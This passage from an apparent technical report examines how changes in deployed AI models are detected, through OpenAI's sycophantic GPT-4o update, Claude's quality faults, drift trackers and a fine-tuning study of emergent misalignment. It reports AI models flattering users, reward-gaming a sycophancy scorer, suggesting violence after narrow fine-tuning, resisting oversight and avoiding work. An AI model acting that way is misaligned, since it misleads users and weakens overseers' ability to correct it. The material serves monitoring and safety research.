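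The experts were right this time, but a single success doesn't reveal their false-alarm rate. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, a company that always acts on their concerns will hold back many good ones. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) suggests that experts may notice subtle shifts better than benchmarks do, but casts doubt on whether their judgments are stable or show how risky an update is. With a record of the experts' past objections and what happened after each one, a company could estimate how much weight to give their concerns.

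### A change outside the rubric

A score can respond to a change only through the qualities its rubric covers. If $s_k$ is a reply's level of quality $k$ and $w_k$ its weight in the score, an update changes the score by

$$\Delta S=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta s_k .$$

A hypothetical update raises correctness and clarity by 0.02 each and flattery by 0.40. The table shows the result under three sets of weights.

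| Evaluator | Correctness | Clarity | Flattery | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric without flattery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Users who enjoy flattery | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.06 |
| Rubric that penalises flattery | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.02 |

OpenAI's offline evaluations resembled the first row, where the fault has no effect on the score, and its A/B test resembled the second, where the fault raises the score. More data would not correct either error, because both come from the weights rather than from chance.

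A rubric that includes flattery can still miss it. If flattery had a weight of −0.05 instead of −0.1, the gains in correctness and clarity would exactly cancel the penalty and leave the total score unchanged, so a team that cares about flattery should track it as a separate score. Averages can also dilute a fault that affects only some users, as with Claude's quality faults of 2025 and 2026.

A test for flattery also needs a limit that would stop a release. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks what such tests would have shown if the company had run them. If they had shown only a modest rise in flattery, and A/B tests showed that users liked the update, OpenAI might still have released it.

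### What a distributional test could have shown

OpenAI mentions no distributional test in its two accounts, so we can only infer what one would have shown. It would almost certainly have found a difference between the old and new replies, because the test by Gao and colleagues often detected fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples, and this update probably involved far more training. But the test would presumably have raised an alarm at every deliberate update, including the five major ones OpenAI had released for GPT-4o since May 2024.

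The size of the difference between old and new replies might have been more useful than the alarm. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. If the difference had been much larger than in earlier updates, engineers would have had a reason to doubt that expectation and read some replies. The size alone would not have shown that the model had become more flattering, since becoming blunter can change replies just as much.

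A test on a single feature can show whether that feature increased or decreased. Staff could, for example, have counted the replies that open with a compliment. But someone has to think of flattery first to choose that feature, and OpenAI's release tests did not check for it.

The choice of reference period also matters. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because returning to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries take to include GG. A monitor that used GG as its reference would have measured only the flattery that HH added.

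### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In its first account, it had already said it would revise how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

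These measures address the specific gap, and the rule on A/B results addresses the decision to release the update. But OpenAI was still under pressure to please users. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less, and many users complained that they had lost the rapport they had built with the old model. Kirgis and colleagues note that Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

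### Measuring flattery since the incident

Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require changes to how companies develop and train models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI made such a change for GPT-5, scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 version that reasons before it answers 0.040 (lower is better). In a random sample of replies to real users from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

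The 69% fall in real traffic is close to the 64% fall in the offline score. But the card gives no absolute rate for real traffic, so the fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.3%. Because the score was also a training reward, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. Thumbs-up ratings had the same weakness in April, when they were also used as a training reward.

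A week after the card appeared, GPT-5's poor SpiralBench results showed that a large relative improvement can also leave serious problems. OpenAI launched an updated default model on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. In an addendum to the card, OpenAI reports that this model gave 65–80% fewer undesirable responses. The update may explain much of the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in early October.

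Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on sycophancy in real conversations. A language model graded about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

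Relationship questions made up 12% of these conversations, so they contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points. As with the support assistant's refund questions, a change in the mix of questions alone would move the average. If the share of relationship questions doubled, the overall rate would rise to about 11%.

Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. It tested each new model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered users, as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic cautions that other parts of the training also changed and that its automated grader makes mistakes. Staff could check only a small subset of the grades by hand, from conversations whose users had given permission.

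Researchers outside the companies have defined flattery in several ways. The table combines descriptions from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|
| SycEval | switching from a correct to an incorrect answer when the user objects |
| Perez and colleagues' questions | agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed |
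| ELEPHANT | excessive protection of the user's self-image |
| SYCON Bench | how soon and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure |

An update can improve one of these scores and worsen another. The April model's praise for a bad business idea would count under ELEPHANT but not under SycEval, which requires a question with a correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. Comparing AI systems with humans helps establish how much agreement is normal, which a drop in score from one model to the next cannot show. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for not studying whether people perceive the replies as flattering.

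A lower sycophancy score can also mean that a model has become harder to persuade in general. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave six models factual questions with a conflicting claim, either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Models that accepted the user's claim more often also accepted the trustworthy source's claim more often. Training a model to resist its users could therefore make it ignore good evidence. SycEval partially checks for this by also recording how often an objection leads a model from a wrong answer to a right one. If that rate falls too, the model has probably just become harder to persuade.

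To test a model in realistic conditions before release, OpenAI now replays old conversations and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations, tracking 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour and looking for new ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the real rate of a behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The search for new behaviours addresses the failure of April 2025 because it doesn't require anyone to name the fault in advance.

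Offline and live results can still disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations, but has no separate section on sycophancy. In these tests, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1%, while trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference. The card also warns against comparing its scores for disallowed content with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, test data and graders change over time.

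## Claude's quality faults of 2025 and 2026, which reached part of the traffic

Anthropic has reported on two periods, in 2025 and 2026, when its Claude models gave worse answers to only some users. Faults like these are harder to detect than OpenAI's flattering update, which reached every ChatGPT user within two days, because the unaffected requests keep the average score close to normal and many users see nothing wrong.

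### Three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

Claude runs on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers reach it through Anthropic's API or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in this system.

The routing error began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens (the context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once). Those servers gave worse replies. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests at first. On 29 August, engineers changed how they distributed traffic between servers and unintentionally raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.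 Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached Bedrock last, on 18 September.

The share of affected people was much larger than the share of affected requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. If 1% of conversations are misrouted at random, someone who starts 36 conversations has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had long runs of bad replies.

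The output corruption began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the Google chips behind Anthropic's own API. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The corruption affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic gives the duration of the Opus 4.1 problem as 56.5 hours.

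The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. Before the software picks a token, it narrows the list of candidates to the most likely ones. On Google's chips, parts of this step used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. As a result, the most likely token was sometimes missing from the list. Anthropic had found this in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, it removed the workaround and deployed new code meant to fix the cause.

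The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a fast approximate search for the most likely tokens. When certain numbers of requests were processed together, the search returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic does not report what share of requests the output corruption or the compiler bug affected.

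### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code returned in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power and had weakened its models on purpose. Anthropic denied this. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API.

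On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. High effort had sometimes made the program appear frozen. The company's own tests had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, along with much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss. It restored the old default on 7 April.

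A caching bug followed on 26 March and affected the same two models. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the stored copy had expired and everything had to be processed again. To reduce that processing, engineers meant the software to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it also did so at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

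On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model briefer. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After new complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

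Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or the margin of error. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a 3% drop by chance, although the same drop in two models makes chance less likely. The company also doesn't report what share of requests each of the three changes affected. The lower effort affected everyone who kept the default, as most users did, while the caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

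### Why detection took weeks

In both periods, Anthropic at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Users began reporting worse replies in early August 2025, but the company did not open an investigation until late that month.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a bug spoils one coding attempt in ten, and Claude repairs nine in ten of those. The pass rate then falls by at most one percentage point, although users wait longer and pay for more tokens. Counting repairs would show the fault more clearly than the pass rate does.

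Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find and reproduce examples. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

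In 2026, Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems through staff use or evaluations. Many employees used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from them. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

After the 2025 bugs, the company promised to develop evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, to run quality evaluations continuously in production, and to build better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. These measures may have helped in 2026, when the company could immediately confirm that the API was unaffected. But the new faults were in the product around the model, which tests of the API alone cannot check.

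Anthropic therefore promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. If a change could reduce intelligence, Anthropic will give it a trial period and release it gradually.

### How unaffected requests dilute a fault

Take a fault that affects 1% of requests and cuts their pass rate from 80% to 40%. The overall pass rate falls to 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 40% = 79.6%. To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% level, a two-sided test needs about

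$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

scored requests in each period. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the overall rates, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.16 in both periods, so

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\times0.32}{0.004^2}\approx157{,}000.$$

Among the affected requests alone, the fall is 40 points, and

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.24)}{0.4^2}\approx20.$$

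A random sample of 2,000 requests contains about 20 affected ones. A team that can identify them therefore needs only a small fraction of the data it would need if it relied on the overall average.

Doubling the affected share doubles the drop in the overall pass rate, so the test needs about a quarter of the data. The table applies the same calculation to the shares Anthropic published for the routing error. The fall from 80% to 40% among misrouted replies is still an assumption, because Anthropic did not publish how much worse those replies were.

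| Share of requests affected | Overall pass rate | Scored requests needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 79.93% | 4.8 million |
| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 79.68% | 245,000 |
| 1% (the example) | 79.60% | 157,000 |
| 16% (worst hour, 31 August) | 73.60% | 680 |

On these assumptions, scoring a few thousand random requests a day could have revealed the error at the end of August, but not in its first three weeks. The calculation also treats requests as independent, but because of the sticky routing, ten requests from one conversation contain less information than ten from different conversations. It is therefore safer to score one request per conversation.

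### Splitting scores by platform, version and task

A team can look for a diluted fault by calculating separate scores for each platform, model version and type of task. In 2025, comparing Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API with Sonnet 4 on Bedrock would probably have helped, because the output corruption and the compiler bug did not affect outside platforms and the routing error rarely did. Both scores come from the same day, so a change in the model itself would affect both. But customers of the two services may ask for different things, so the comparison should use the same type of task or a probe set.

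Splitting by four platforms, five model versions and ten types of task makes 200 slices, each of which needs its own test. If nothing has changed, 200 tests at the 5% level produce ten false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test to 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 3.66 and raises the required sample in an affected slice from 20 to about 51.

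The correction often reduces statistical power, as *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* confirms, but here the loss is small compared with the gain from avoiding dilution. Scoring 51 requests in each of 200 slices takes about 10,000 requests per period, compared with 157,000 for the overall average. A team that repeats the tests every day also needs to control the extra false alarms from repeated testing, for example with a separate e-process for each slice.

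Splitting the scores helps only if the fault affects some slices more than others. The caching bug affected sessions resumed after an hour, whatever their platform or task, so every slice would have contained both affected and unaffected sessions. Splitting by model version can also mislead. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports complaints from users that Claude Code gives some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model, so a score labelled "Opus" may include Haiku's output.

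Logs can help if they record technical details such as which server answered and how much time had passed since the user's last message. A gradual release also helps, because the team knows which users have received the change and can compare them with everyone else.

### What tests on output tokens could have caught

Anthropic's reports do not cover distributional tests on output tokens, but the way each fault worked suggests how such tests would have performed.

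The output corruption would have been the easiest to detect. If one English reply in 100,000 normally contains stray Thai characters and a bug raises this to one in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 replies will contain about ten such replies on average instead of 0.1. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The compiler bug could also have appeared in the output, but this depended on how many requests the chips processed together and even on whether debugging tools were running, so a probe set run on a quiet test server could have missed it. On the live service, a tester could send prompts with one overwhelmingly likely first token at a temperature of zero and treat any other first token as a sign of a possible fault. Tracking log-probabilities might not have helped, because the error occurred after the model had calculated them.

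Unaffected replies dilute the routing error's effect on a test on tokens, just as they do on a quality score. The test by Dima and colleagues detected a new model only once its share of the texts had risen by several percentage points. By that standard, a misrouted share of 0.8% would have been too small to detect and 16% probably large enough, although the misrouted replies came from the same model and may have been harder to distinguish from the rest.

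The lower reasoning effort and the word limits would have immediately triggered an alarm in any test of output length, but the alarm would not have shown that the code was worse.

A probe set of single messages would have missed the caching bug, which was triggered only when a conversation sat idle for an hour. A test on the rate of cache misses might have caught it without anyone reading conversations, because the bug forced the service to process text again instead of reading it from the cache. Anthropic believes this reprocessing is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

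### Independent trackers of Claude Code

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's logs, so several developers have built their own monitors. MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It uses the same command-line program as customers, so it measures the product and the model together. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* advises developers to ignore a single bad day and look for a pattern across several days that also appears in running time, tool calls or token use.

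The size of the random variation explains this advice. If the tasks are independent and the pass rate is near 50%, the 95% interval is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}},$$

or about 14 points for one day's 50 runs, 5 points for a week's 350 and 2.5 points for a month's 1,500. In early 2026, a user reported on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the tracker showed a significant fall of about 4 points over the previous month. In the same thread, copied on frontpage, a co-author of the original SWE-bench attributed much of the daily movement to the small sample and recommended 300 tasks, run five or ten times a day.

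The formula somewhat overstates the noise, because the tracker repeats the same tasks. Suppose Claude passes each task in one half of the set 90% of the time and each task in the other half 10% of the time. The average is still 50%, but the daily interval shrinks to about 8 points, because each task usually gives the same result from day to day. Comparing each task with its own past results would make the tracker more sensitive at no extra cost.

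OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, for example because their tests reject correct solutions. If a model always fails the broken tasks, a 10-point drop on the sound ones lowers its overall score by only 7 points.

StanAngeloff, in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, noted on 6 April 2026 that MarginLab's tracker showed "Nominal", although both the lower reasoning effort and the caching bug were in place that day. A tracker that starts each task afresh would not trigger the caching bug, and the lower reasoning effort may have had too small an effect to detect. The later word limits lasted four days, or about 200 runs, for which the interval is 7 points, but the drop Anthropic found was only 3%.

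AI Stupid Level, another tracker, tests 25 models from several companies. According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection*, it runs seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and applies the Page-Hinkley test to the daily median scores. This test is closely related to CUSUM. If $x_t$ is the median on day $t$ and $\bar x_t$ the running mean, it calculates

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+(\bar x_t-x_t-\delta)$$

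and raises an alarm when $m_t$ is more than $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far. For coding, the tolerance $\delta$ is 0.01 and the limit $\lambda$ is 0.30.

These constants suggest a scale from 0 to 1, on which a fall of ten points adds about 0.09 a day and triggers an alarm on the fourth day. A fall of three points adds only 0.02 a day and takes at least 15 days, or longer because the running mean also falls. To detect sudden collapses, the tracker sends two fixed prompts every hour and uses Welch's t-test to compare the average of recent scores with the previous week's average. In a replay of old data, it detected all 22 simulated falls from 100 to 50, with a median delay of four hours. But the tracker tests models through their APIs, so it would probably have missed the 2026 faults in Claude Code.

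Code Canary collects ratings from developers instead of running tests. After each coding session, developers answer a short prompt about whether the agent completed the task, how good the code was and how many corrections it needed (Benenson, 2026, *Introducing*). The website splits the ratings by programming language, type of task and size of project. The ratings cover real work, including long and interrupted sessions. However, the raters are volunteers, and annoyed developers may be more likely to respond. The raters' standards and projects also change over time.

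Users can detect changes in how an agent works from their own logs. InfoQ attributes an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions to Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from the user's data, gives the detailed figures. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

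These large changes in behaviour fit the complaints, but their cause is uncertain. Reads per edit were already falling in mid-February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Nolan reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told users that Opus 4.6 had begun setting its own amount of reasoning in early February. Cherny also argued that the analysis mistook hidden reasoning for reduced reasoning.

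The user's work changed too. They ran one to three sessions at a time in February and more than five or ten in March, and the number of requests rose 80-fold. The reference period contained only about 1,200 edits, and the weekly ratio of reads to edits had already dropped from 21.8 to 5.2 during that period.

The analysis also counts 173 alarms, all after 8 March, from a script that detects phrases the agent uses to avoid work. The user wrote the script in response to such incidents, so there may be no earlier alarms only because the script did not yet exist. Running it on the older logs would show whether the phrases were new. Repeating some of the January tasks in March would have distinguished a change in the agent from a change in its workload.

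## Models fine-tuned on harmful advice and judged with reasoning on and off

A tester who repeats the same questions over time must also know how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed. In October 2026, Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, published a method that measures this variation first. He then tested how small a change it could detect by applying it to models he had deliberately made worse.

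The models were fine-tuned on bad advice to make them worse. Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. A company that fine-tunes its support assistant on old billing conversations could change how the assistant handles other requests, and tests of its billing answers would not show the change.

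### Questions, doses and a null test

The method uses three sets of questions. Thirty questions on self-interest check whether the model declines money, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require, and thirty on oversight check whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Another language model wrote six paraphrases of each of these 60 questions. The third set has 35 harmful requests from the standard benchmark HarmBench. An LLM judge, Llama-3.3-70B, sorts every reply into a category, and only one category per question counts as aligned.

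Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose, and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. He measured drift as the difference in aligned rate between a fine-tuned model and the same model trained only on correct advice. This control separates the effect of harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself, which lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points even when all the advice was correct.

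In the null test, each model answers every question twice and Kaplan compares the two samples. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40, as expected by chance.

To find the source of the noise, Kaplan had the judge rescore 600 replies, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the main comparisons, the judge contributed 2–16% of the variance and the models' randomness 73–96%, so more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. Rescoring reveals only random errors, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time still gives consistent labels.

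The smallest drift that the method detects with 80% power at the 5% level is 2.8 standard errors. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the sample-size formula for diluted faults.) In one comparison with Llama, this was 10.8 points with 30 questions. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a drift of 5 points would take

$$30\times\left(\frac{10.8}{5}\right)^2\approx140$$

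questions. More paraphrases are a poor substitute, because answers to the same question resemble one another. In Kaplan's data this raised the variance of a comparison by up to three times, so 360 replies could contain as little information as 120 independent ones.

When a comparison shows no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed. He finds the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval, so an interval from −2.9 to +0.9 gives a bound of 2.9 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the comparison detected no drift, but the interval ran from −8.6 to +4.2, so it could have missed a fall of more than 8 points.

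### Reasoning kept the drift out of the answers

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a setting switches this off. Llama 3.1 has no reasoning mode. The table shows the self-interest drift in percentage points, followed by the share of new medical questions to which Qwen gave harmful answers.

| Harmful share of training advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
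| Drift, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Drift, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed steadily more drift as the harmful share rose, although the drift at 25% was too small to distinguish from zero. A tester who used only the default setting, reasoning on, would have passed the model trained on 75% harmful advice. An operator who later switched off reasoning to save money would then have been running a model that had drifted.

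In a separate experiment, reasoning capped at 256 tokens still reduced the drift at 75% from 21 points to 5, even though the cap usually cut the reasoning off before it was finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence, the drift fell from 23 points to 15, but this reduction may be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that the model planned something harmful and then gave a harmless answer. Kaplan also had the judge score the reasoning and found this pattern in fewer than 2% of replies. The opposite pattern, aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer, was more common at the 100% dose, occurring in 22 of 335 replies. These counts are rough because the judge had been checked only on answers.

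Drift is smaller with reasoning on partly because reasoning raises the aligned rate of every version, and models near 100% have less room to differ. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, give a rough estimate of how much this explains. Without reasoning, the aligned rate fell from 87.8% to 57.4% at the 75% dose, a fall of about 1.68 in log-odds. With reasoning, the control model reached 96.6%, and the same fall from there would leave about 84%, a drift of 12 points. Kaplan measured 1.2 points, so reasoning must have done more than raise the scores towards 100%.

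Kaplan offers two further explanations. Reasoning may allow the original safety training to override the behavior learned in fine-tuning. Or the fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning, because the training examples contained none. Training on examples that include reasoning would test the second explanation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports related experiments in which such training only partly prevented misalignment that appears in particular contexts.

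Fine-tuning also made Qwen run out of tokens more often, which can be measured without a judge. The unmodified model almost never used up its 8,000 tokens before answering. The version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version trained on harmful advice did so on 40%. A distributional test on unfinished replies would have detected a change to the model, but the two percentages are too close to tell which version was harmful.

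### An average over seven tendencies

Before the main study, Kaplan ran a broader set of questions on seven dimensions, including honesty about errors and holding a correct answer under pressure. The overall aligned rate of the model trained on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which was no evidence of drift. But the aligned rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight. Two falls of that size lower an equally weighted average of seven dimensions by only about 5 points, which is too small a change for that run to distinguish from noise.

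With so many dimensions, the largest fall is likely to be partly due to chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the two dimensions that had moved most. Scores on the new self-interest questions fell 12 points with reasoning on. The oversight result did not replicate with reasoning on, although oversight clearly drifted with reasoning off.

Domingues and colleagues examined the same problem in 104 combinations of eight models and 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

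$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{1-r_{\text{old}}}.$$

A rise in deceptive answers from 50% to 75% therefore counts as 0.5. Most studies report a single misalignment rate based on eight open questions, and this rate tracked the average change in these profiles well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But two fine-tuned models with identical single rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times what resampling the questions would produce. Training on insecure code gave a single rate of zero even though discrimination rose by 0.18.

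### What two small models can show

Kaplan's study covers two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and other models may respond very differently. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models and reported that larger models were more affected. Kaplan's results are not enough to predict whether reasoning would hide drift in a large commercial model.

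The drift was also artificial, since a company is unlikely to accidentally train a model on 6,000 answers of which 4,500 are harmful. The study did not test a supplier's routine updates. Most doses had only one training run, and results for the unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers.

Kaplan is the only author, and AI models helped him with the code, the analysis and the drafts. He decided which answers count as aligned, and he counts a hedged reply to a self-interest question as misaligned. Another researcher might classify the answers differently. He has published the scores and the code, so others can check the calculations, but they must ask him for the replies.

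### When a judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it scores, because its constant errors disappear in a before-and-after comparison. If the true scores are $s_0$ and $s_1$ and the judge always adds a bias $b$, then

$$(s_1+b)-(s_0+b)=s_1-s_0.$$

With yes-or-no labels, the cancellation is incomplete. If the judge catches a share $c$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the calculation for the X-ray classifier's flagged patients applies here too. When the harmful share goes from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the measured change is

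$$(c-f)(h_1-h_0).$$

Wrongly flagged answers no longer add to the total, but both false flags and missed harmful answers make the measured change smaller than the true one. Kaplan's judge caught 77% of known harmful medical answers and flagged none of the correct ones. If it was equally accurate on Qwen's answers, the 54% in the table corresponds to a true rate of about 70%. If the judge flags some kind of harm no more often than harmless text, the measured change for that kind of harm is zero.

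The argument fails when the judge's errors depend on the version it scores. Suppose the true share of harmful answers rises from 20% to 30%, but the new version's harmful answers are subtler and the judge catches 50% of them instead of 77%. The measured rate then falls slightly, from 15.4% to 15%. The null test does not detect this problem, because both of its samples come from the same model and are written in the same style. People have to label some replies from both versions to find out whether the judge's error rates differ between them.

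To check the judge, Kaplan labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60. The judge's labels matched theirs 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position, but it also assigned categories to replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. The main results held without those replies, but three marginal ones disappeared, including a 6-point drift in Qwen, with reasoning on, after training on risky financial advice.

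A judge's errors also stop being constant at the end of a scale. If a lenient judge adds one point on a seven-point scale, replies that deserve 6 and 7 both receive 7. Kaplan used a second judge with a seven-point scale. With reasoning on, it gave the top mark to 97% of replies from the model trained on correct advice, and it missed the drift at the 75% dose too. The argument also requires the judge to stay the same, which a team cannot assume if a supplier updates it.

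### Reading drift from a model's activations

Someone who runs the model can look inside it instead. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, a tester gives the model the same questions under instructions to be honest and under instructions to deceive. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the average activations in the two cases, the direction is

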